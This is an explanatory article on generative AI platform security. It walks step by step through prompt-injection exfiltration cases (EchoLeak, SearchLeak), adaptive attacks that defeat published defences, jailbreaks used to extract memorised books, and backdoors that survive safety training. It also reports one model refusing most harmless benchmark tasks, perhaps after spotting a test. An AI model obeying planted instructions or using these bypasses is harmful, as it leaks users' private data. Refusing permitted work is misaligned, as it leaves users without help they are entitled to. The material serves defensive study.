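# Security of generative AI platforms, and their use in cyber defence

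## What a generative AI platform is made of, and where it can be attacked

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content resembling the material its developers trained it on. Most users reach a model only through a generative AI platform, which consists of the model and the servers, data stores, code libraries, repositories and connected tools used to offer it. A public chatbot is part of such a platform, and so is an assistant that an insurance firm builds for its claims staff on a model it rents from another company.

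How much harm a fault can do depends largely on what the platform connects the model to. A model that only produces text can give a false or offensive answer. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that when the model also has access to files, email and databases, bad text can lead to a deleted record or a sent message. Companies have been making those connections quickly, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that defences repeatedly lagged behind.

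The phrase "security of and by generative AI platforms" is the title of a paper by Hayagreevan and Khamaru (2024), two security consultants at IBM. Security *of* a platform means protecting the platform itself, while security *by* a platform means using generative AI to defend other systems. This defence can include sorting the alerts that reach a security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks), reconstructing a break-in and repairing faulty software. A company that relies on a model for its defence also has to secure the model, so the two overlap. Attackers can use the same models. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop held at Google in June 2023, called this a dual-use dilemma. It left open which side would gain in the long run.

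### What there is to protect

Security engineers traditionally sort harms by which of three goals they violate. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, and a chatbot violates it by showing one customer another customer's address. Integrity means that nobody can alter data, or how a system behaves, without permission, and a stranger violates it by steering a chatbot into recommending a fraudulent shop. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, and a flood of junk requests violates it by bringing a chatbot to a halt.

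*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds misuse to these. Misuse means getting round the restrictions that a model's owner has placed on it, for example to obtain help with a crime. The system may still work normally for everyone else. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add five goals, including "agency control", which means that the system never exceeds what its user intended or its organisation permits.

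A credential is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. Both people and programs use credentials. For example, a program sends an API key, which is a long string of characters, with each request so that the provider (the company that runs a model and sells access to it) knows which account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can usually spend the owner's money. Least privilege is the rule of giving a program or person only the access that its task needs, which limits what an attacker can do with a stolen credential or a hijacked program.

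### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an employee of a wholesaler asks the company chatbot what the company's contract with the haulage firm says about late deliveries, and asks it to email the answer to their manager.

The question goes first to the application, which is ordinary software. It checks who is logged in and combines the question with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the company's developers wrote. An attacker at this point is a user with bad intentions. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction against the wishes of its user or operator. It is called *direct* prompt injection when the user types it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its restrictions should block. Prompt extraction means getting the model to reveal its system prompt. This is often easy. Vassilev and colleagues cite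 an experiment in which a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60 per cent of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Developers should therefore keep passwords and private data out of the system prompt.

The model was not trained on the haulage contract, so the application searches the company's documents and pastes the best-matching passages into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search ignores who is asking, an employee can read the salary list simply by asking about salaries. If an outsider can get a document into the collection, such as a supplier's PDF or an incoming email, that document can contain instructions to the model. This is *indirect* prompt injection, and its victim is usually the person asking the question. The planted instructions can change the answer or cause private data to leak. An attacker can also plant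 false facts by writing a document that the search will rank highly.

Next, the prompt has to reach a model. Many companies rent models from several providers and use a gateway library to give their programmers a single way to call all of them. The library is small, but every prompt and answer passes through it, and it handles the API keys for each provider. An attacker who tampers with it can read the traffic or steal the keys without knowing anything about AI.

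The hosted model runs on the provider's machines, where the text of the prompt may also end up in logs. Attackers who can do no more than send questions still have several options:

- Training-data extraction recovers passages that the model memorised from its training text.
- Membership inference estimates whether a particular record was in that text.
- Model extraction uses many queries to learn a model's hidden parameters or to copy its abilities.
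- Resource exhaustion ties up the service with very long inputs or endless loops. Where the victim pays by usage, the attack may show up mainly on the bill, and security researchers then call it denial of wallet.

The model needs a tool to send the email. It writes text that names the tool and fills in the details, and the surrounding software carries out the request. An agent is software that repeats this cycle, feeding each result back to the model until a task is complete. The number of available tools has grown fast. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 public servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

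Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the "confused deputy" the most dangerous attack pattern. For example, an employee authorises an agent to read contracts and send mail, the agent reads a document written by an attacker, and the attacker's text makes the agent use the employee's authority for the attacker's purposes. Of the eleven families of attack in their survey, only tool misuse and supply-chain compromise have a frequent primary impact on all three of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

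Finally, the model's output can also do damage. Some applications insert it into a web page or run it as a command without a person checking it first, so anyone who can influence the output can influence the page or the command.

### The model's own history

The model supply chain is everything a deployed model depends on: training data, weights, file formats, code libraries, build systems, hosting and suppliers. The wholesaler in the example controls almost none of it.

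The server that runs the model also runs a lot of third-party code, most of which arrives through build pipelines, the automated systems that test, package and publish software. An attacker who obtains a pipeline's publishing credentials can issue a tampered version under the real developer's name, and customers install it as a routine update. A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines avoids sending prompts to a provider, but it also lacks the provider's refusal rules and usage logs. Criminals who download the same model can also use it without those controls.

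Before deploying a model, an organisation often downloads it from a repository such as Hugging Face, where people publish models and datasets. An attacker can upload a doctored model under a name that resembles a reputable developer's. Attackers can also tamper with smaller files. An adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model, can change the model's behaviour without altering its original weights. A doctored tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model processes, can change how the model receives dangerous strings. Model signing adds a cryptographic signature to the files, which can show who published them and that nobody has altered them since.

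The main download is the weights file, which contains the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Some file formats can also carry program code that runs as soon as a computer loads the file. Malicious code of this kind is ordinary malware, and scanners can look for it. Harmful behaviour stored in the numbers themselves is much harder to find. If a developer keeps its weights private, attackers may also try to steal the file.

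Training produces the numbers, usually in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples and on human judgements of its answers. An attacker with access to any stage can install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In model poisoning, an attacker builds such a model and offers it to others as a foundation for their own. Retraining may not remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Fine-tuning can also enable misuse, since a short extra round can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

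In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data that change what a model learns. Defenders cannot read all of this data to look for such examples. By one estimate that NIST quotes, a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text to make the best use of computing power. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a few lapsed domains from the list and put new content on them. A simple remedy is for the publisher of the list to include a hash of each page, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that anyone who downloads the page can check whether it has changed. This check does not detect pages that were already poisoned when the publisher first recorded them.

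### Instructions and data arrive in one stream

Much of the above would be familiar to someone who secured websites twenty years ago. Prompt injection looks familiar too, because it resembles SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into, say, the name field of a web form, and a badly written program passes it to the database as a command. Engineers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entries separately, so that the database never treats an entry as a command.

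In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks misleads people. His example is a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The developer thinks of the request as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Models have no equivalent of SQL's parameterised query, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. The weakness also affects defensive uses, because a model that sorts security alerts has to process file names, email subjects and log entries that attackers may have written.

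Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, made a theorem out of this. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Imagine a guesser who sees such a vector and has to say whether it came from the developer's trusted instructions or from untrusted content, with even odds beforehand. The best possible guesser still errs with probability

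½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce vectors in identical proportions and 1 if they never produce the same vector. At a TV of 0.9 the guesser is wrong one time in twenty. Words like "write" and "you" occur in instructions and in documents alike, and each gets the same vector in both places, so TV stays below 1. The network then mixes vectors from the whole input when it computes its output, including the output that decides whether to refuse a request or call a tool. Training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can re-encode the same request in endlessly many ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared network can guarantee that a change of encoding will leave those decisions alone.

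This result rules out a perfect guarantee, but it does not estimate how often attacks succeed against a well-trained model. The paper assumes the overlap, rather than deriving it, for vectors deeper in the network, which carry context as well as the word itself. It also exempts designs in which software outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

Researchers are still trying to train models to distinguish instructions from data. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a method that wraps each instruction and piece of data in a labelled block and trains the model to carry out only the instructions named in an explicit call. This may well make injections rarer, but the labels pass through the same network as everything else, so the theorem, if it holds, applies to them too.

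Most of the practical advice therefore concerns the software around the model. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model processing mail from strangers would then have no access to sensitive tools. This rule applies the principle of least privilege, but Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024) were pessimistic about that principle in *Generative AI Security*. They argued that people give assistants open-ended requests, so a developer can seldom know in advance which data and tools a task will need. For example, the wholesaler's employee wanted the chatbot to read a contract and send an email in one request. A strict rule would block the email or ask the employee to confirm it, and a theorem can't determine how much of this users will tolerate.

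### Nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights

A programmer can read an ordinary program's source code and find the line that deletes files, but a model has no such line because its behaviour arises from billions of numbers acting together. A backdoored model can pass every standard test if none of them includes the trigger.

This undermines some familiar security practices. Antivirus software looks for known patterns, but a behaviour hidden in a model's weights may not have a recognisable pattern. Software companies fix a flaw by changing the faulty part, but Zhu and colleagues note that a model's abilities may be entangled in the same weights, so editing one can disturb others. The NIST report suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the rest of the system to limit the harm from a bad output.

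Researchers have made progress in interpreting a model's weights but cannot yet explain them fully. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand completely how neural networks work by breaking them into parts that people can understand. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that over the previous year the team had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

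More modest aims look achievable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that had deliberately been given hidden behaviours, including backdoors. They compared each neuron (a single small computing unit) with its counterpart in the model's earlier, unmodified version. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but it requires a trustworthy earlier version, which a company that downloads a model from a stranger may not have.

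## Data leaks through planted instructions: the Copilot email flaw of 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws). It is an unusually well-documented case of indirect prompt injection. Ravia (2025) gave Aim Labs' own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, worked out which safeguard failed at each step.

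The attack got past four protections Microsoft had in place for Copilot. Microsoft filtered incoming text for injected instructions, removed outside links from answers, restricted the sites from which the browser could load images, and had Copilot cite its sources.

### From an email to the attacker's server

Only employees can use an organisation's Copilot, but anyone can email an employee. Microsoft ran incoming content through a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the human recipient, without mentioning an AI or an assistant.

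The email then sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieves it. "Zero-click" therefore means that the victim does not have to click on anything, though they do have to use Copilot. Search systems of this kind often represent each passage as a point in a space where passages on similar subjects lie close together, and retrieve the passages nearest to the question. An email about one subject would rarely be retrieved, so Aim Labs wrote a very long email that the search would cut into chunks, and repeated the same instructions under headings about common office matters, such as onboarding and leave. The researchers did not know how Copilot's search worked internally, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

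At this point Copilot placed a stranger's text in the same prompt as the company's private documents. Reddy and Gujral class this as a failure of least privilege. Ravia calls the next step an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data from inside it.

The attacker still needed a way to get the data out, and Copilot could not send emails by itself. The planted instructions were to add the most sensitive information in the model's context to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. When a browser requests an address, the server can record all of it, so the attacker could read the data in the server's log. Microsoft's link filter should have removed the address from the answer, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the plain-text notation Copilot uses for formatting. A writer can also put the address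 lower down, like a footnote, and the filter missed links written that way.

A link sends data only when the user clicks it, but a browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the answer. The footnote trick worked for images too. The last barrier was the page's content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's site was not on the list, but many Microsoft services were. Aim Labs first found a SharePoint service that would fetch any address passed to it, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. It then found a Teams service that required no invitation. The browser requested the image through Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

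Copilot's source references might still have led the victim back to the email. The attackers prevented this by planting another instruction, disguised as a compliance rule, not to mention the email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Anything in the model's context could leak, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had fetched. The context did not include everything the employee could open, because Copilot fetches only what its search ranks as relevant.

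Microsoft's advisory of 11 June 2025, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), scores the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, a critical rating. Microsoft had already fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content, and reportedly offers options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts.

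Reddy and Gujral call the Copilot attack the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system, although the "theft" was a demonstration. Willison (2025), commenting on Aim Labs' report, called it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes them all to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Willison's description seems more useful, since a developer can stop the leak by removing any one of the three.

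### A similar leak in 2026

A year later Microsoft had to fix another data leak in the same product. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes the flaw, which the security company Varonis found in the enterprise search feature. The attack required one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated any text in the part of the link meant for search terms as a prompt, and carried it out as soon as the page opened. An attacker could make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put, for example, the title of an email into the address of an image. Email titles often contain login codes.

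Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in an answer into harmless text, but applied it only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The image policy did not block the request either, because it allowed Bing, and Bing's search-by-image feature fetches any picture address a user supplies. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

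The last step is nearly the same as in EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. Taler advises security teams to treat every approved site that fetches addresses on request as a possible route for data to leave, and developers to clean the output before the browser displays any of it. This is ordinary web engineering and causes users little inconvenience. But it blocks only one route at a time, and large companies run many services that could provide others.

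Other companies have this problem too. In August 2026 Varonis disclosed a one-click data leak in the assistant of Atlassian, which makes workplace software. The same month Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw that let attackers extract data through a crafted link, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

### Why a better filter would not settle the matter

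Filtering out the malicious email before the model reads it is harder than filtering out SQL injection, because ordinary language lacks SQL's fixed grammar, in which particular characters end a piece of data and begin a command.

English has no special characters that a filter could use to recognise an attack. The EchoLeak email read like a request to a colleague, as most office mail does. A sentence such as "please compile the project files" may be an attack or an honest request, depending on who sent it and who will act on it. A filter strict enough to stop every such sentence would also stop a lot of honest mail. Ravia adds that developers need good collections of real injections to train a classifier, and that these are scarce.

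Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about website firewalls in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*. These firewalls look for known patterns in structured requests, but a prompt injection can be a well-formed request that is suspicious only in its meaning. The paper proposes a firewall that would also check meaning and track a conversation over time. It would use classifiers or another language model to do this, so an attacker could try to word the injection to get past those too. The injection detector in the IBM consultants' design has the same problem.

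Reddy and Gujral first suggest wrapping outside text in labels and telling the model never to obey anything inside them. Like LLMON's labelled blocks, this relies on the model to follow the rule. Researchers have since rigorously tested a very similar defence.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers of defences often test them on a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests reveal very little, because a real attacker studies the defence first and then designs an attack to beat it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to beat 12 published defences this way, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks.

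Each of the team's automated attacks proposed some attack texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to produce the next batch. One version used a language model to rewrite the most promising texts, another trained the attacking model on its successes, and a third used the target model's internal calculations to choose words. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

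| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known attacks | Every case tested |
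| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1 per cent of the standard fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2 per cent. The automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time on a subset of the scenarios, and the human competitors together succeeded on all of them.

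MELON, a defence against planted instructions, runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from planted text, since the user's request was missing from the second run. Attackers who knew this evaded the check by adding a condition to the planted text, so that the harmful instructions did not apply during a summary. The agent then took the harmful action only in the first run, which left MELON no match to detect.

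These percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues evaluated each defence with its original test, and the tests differ. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, used a search program that received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. An attacker emailing a stranger's Copilot gets no such feedback, although they could rehearse on their own subscription. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but their evidence counts against relying on one to stop a determined attacker.

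### Newer models are harder to fool

Most of this concerns defences added to models of 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained models to resist injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

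Competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a low rate per attempt is reassuring only if the attacker has few attempts, and attackers can easily send many emails. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1 per cent. A single safety figure for a model also means little without knowing what the model was connected to, since none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment.

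Two papers from autumn 2026 report very different success rates for prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), published in November, reports that attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that on average 19.6 per cent of attack runs compromised the agent. The two tests used different attacks and models, which could account for much of the gap. The lower figure also comes from replaying old attacks, the method that Nasr and colleagues warned about. The November paper also uses AI agents to develop new attacks, and concludes that more capable models might remain vulnerable to sophisticated injections that evolve alongside them.

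### Limiting what an injected instruction can reach

A different approach is to assume that some injections will fool the model and to design the software to limit the damage. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains plainly how it works.

CaMeL uses two models, or two copies of one. The first, the planner, receives the user's request but never the untrusted documents. It writes a short program that lists the steps, and ordinary software runs it. When a step involves reading an untrusted document, the software gives the document to the second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a summary. The software labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before every use of a tool, the software checks these labels against rules the developer has written.

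Suppose the wholesaler's employee asks for the late-delivery terms in the haulage contract to be emailed to their manager. The planner writes a program that finds the contract, extracts the terms and emails them. If the contract contains a planted instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the planner never receives it, and the program has no step to carry it out. The planted text could still falsify the terms.

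EchoLeak would have tested the other half of the design. The attacker did not need Copilot to do anything unplanned, because the stolen data travelled inside the answer the employee had asked for. A quarantined model that read the hostile email and the private files together could have produced the same image address. To stop the attack, the software would have needed a rule about what a displayed answer may contain, as well as rules about tools.

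Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how much separating planning from reading reduces task completion, with no such rules switched on. They tested systems in which one coordinating agent hands parts of a job to specialised agents. The table gives the percentage of 97 harmless office, banking and travel tasks that each system completed, and the percentage of attacks that succeeded without CaMeL.

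| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 2.1 |

With CaMeL, attacks succeeded at most 0.5 per cent of the time for any model. Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused 52 of the harmless tasks, perhaps after identifying the setting as a security test. On the other 45, its score fell from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent. On a second benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, though GPT-5.5's fell by only 5.4.

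Much of the loss comes from having to plan before reading. If an employee asks an assistant to do whatever a customer's email requests, the planner cannot list the steps in advance. A normal agent would read the email before choosing its steps, which also makes it vulnerable.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so on the table's numbers a company that added CaMeL would lose 13 points and gain nothing. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded, and CaMeL would limit the agent's actions however clever the next attack was. That limit seems worth the lost points for an agent that can move money, but probably not for one that summarises newsletters.

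The limit also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague over Slack. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but then pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and it reduced successful attacks to zero. It also lowered GPT-5.5's score on the tasks in the table by another 7 points and GPT-4.1's by another 13.

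Even a correctly separated plan usually contains choices, such as what to do if a page fails to load, and an attacker can alter what the agent reads so that it makes the wrong choice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It matters most for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. Their plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as those of agents with ordinary tools.

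CaMeL also trusts the user's request. In the 2026 search flaw, the link submitted the attacker's words as though the employee had typed them, so CaMeL's planner would have treated them as the user's request and written a program to carry them out. Only a rule restricting where mailbox data may go could then have stopped the leak.

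## What can be taken through the chat interface: training text and model abilities

CaMeL and the other defences above protect users' private data from outsiders, but a provider can also lose training text and model abilities to its own customers. A customer who asks enough questions can get a model to recite parts of its training text, or can collect the model's answers and train a competing model on them. Neither requires a break-in, unlike stealing the weights file or a supplier's training data.

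### Text the model has memorised

A model may memorise passages that appear often enough in its training data, such as software licences, poems or someone's contact details, and can then reproduce them word for word.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguished two ways of measuring this. A passage is *discoverably* memorised if the model completes it when given the exact text that precedes it in the training data. It is *extractably* memorised if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt p that makes the model output the passage x exactly:

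Gen(p) = x.

Extractable memorisation is the one that matters for security, because outsiders don't usually have the training data.

Earlier research had found that models could complete roughly 1 per cent of their training data when prompted with the preceding text. Yet the best-known attack by outsiders had verifiably recovered only about 600 passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It was unclear whether outsiders could not extract more text or could not tell when they had. Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on models whose training data is public, so they could check every output by computer. They counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens were identical to the training data. Between about 0.2 and 1.4 per cent of the tokens the models produced belonged to such matches, so the old attack had worked much better than anyone had realised.

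The same attack recovered almost nothing from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to hold conversations instead of continuing whatever text it received. But when the team asked it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began producing ordinary web text, some of it copied from its training data. For $200, the team recovered more than 10,000 memorised examples and estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. The trick worked only on that model, but it showed that training a model to behave like an assistant can hide memorised text without removing it. The team gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing the attack.

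### Whole books from commercial models

Providers have since added refusals and filters meant to stop models reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. An open-weight model was already known to have memorised most of the books.

The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak called Best-of-N, sending many versions of the request with random changes to spelling, capitals and word order until one worked. They then kept asking each model to continue, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying more of the book.

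To avoid coincidental matches, the researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. They also tested the models on a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and no model could continue even its opening. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost excludes the jailbreak.

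| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Even the 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words.

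Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, since they used different settings for each model and jailbroke only two of them. GPT-4.1's score is low because it refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more, so the 4 per cent is a minimum for what GPT-4.1 had memorised.

The results matter more for copyright cases than for piracy, because there are cheaper ways to pirate Harry Potter than spending $120 on a jailbroken chatbot. Judges are deciding whether a model that has memorised a book counts as a copy of it. In two American cases in 2025, judges found that training on books can be fair use, and both noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce their works to any substantial extent. A German court ruled that both the text a model recites and the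 text memorised inside it can infringe copyright, and OpenAI has appealed.

The book results are weaker evidence about personal data, because famous novels appear in web collections many times, while a private letter may appear only once. Models almost never memorise a passage that appears only once in their training data, so the people most at risk are probably those whose details have been copied across web pages.

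### A mathematical limit on memorisation

Refusals and filters are meant to stop a model from outputting text it has memorised. Differential privacy limits what the model can memorise, by ensuring that leaving any one item out of the training data would have made little difference to the trained model.

Let M be the training process, which involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one item. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

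Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how many times more likely that one item can make any result, and δ (delta) allows a small excess over that limit. Lower values of both mean stronger privacy.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a small open-weight model with a billion weights that Google trained this way from the start. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 0.00000000011, and an "item" is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose one sequence contains a woman's phone number, and a model trained without that sequence would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the number in reply to a given prompt. Including the sequence can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, because e² is about 7.39 and δ adds a negligible amount.

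In ordinary training, software calculates how each batch of examples should change the weights, then updates them. In private training, it calculates a separate change for each sequence, caps the size of each change at a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the total. No sequence can then have much effect, and the noise obscures the effect it does have. Noise also makes learning harder, so developers compensate with very large batches. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, gives an average batch of about 518,000 sequences.

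VaultGemma's developers tested it for memorisation with about a million samples of its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some.

Training with differential privacy greatly reduced the model's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2 per cent, while the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B, trained without differential privacy, scored 39.8. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible ending for a short passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1 and Gemma 3 1B scored 61.0. In a blog post announcing the model, also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) judged it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap may be due to Gemma 3's newer design, since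 VaultGemma followed the recipe for Gemma 2.

The loss of factual knowledge is partly inherent, because the training protects private details and other rare facts alike. If a phone number and the date of an obscure battle each occur in only one sequence, the model learns neither. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of longer answers. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2 per cent, compared with 51.9 for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7 for the older GPT-2.

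Repeated text weakens the guarantee. If the same phone number occurs in k sequences, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). VaultGemma's developers report that a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times. With seven copies, the factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million, and the bound on the one-in-a-million chance rises above 100 per cent. The bound then guarantees nothing, although the actual risk may be far lower.

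In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained similarly but without differential privacy, completed 10.9 per cent, and Llama 3.2 1B, which is about VaultGemma's size, completed 10.7 per cent. They did not have Google's training data, so they could not tell how often each passage appeared in it. Their result is compatible with Google's finding of no memorisation, because Google sampled its test passages at random and few of them would have been heavily repeated.

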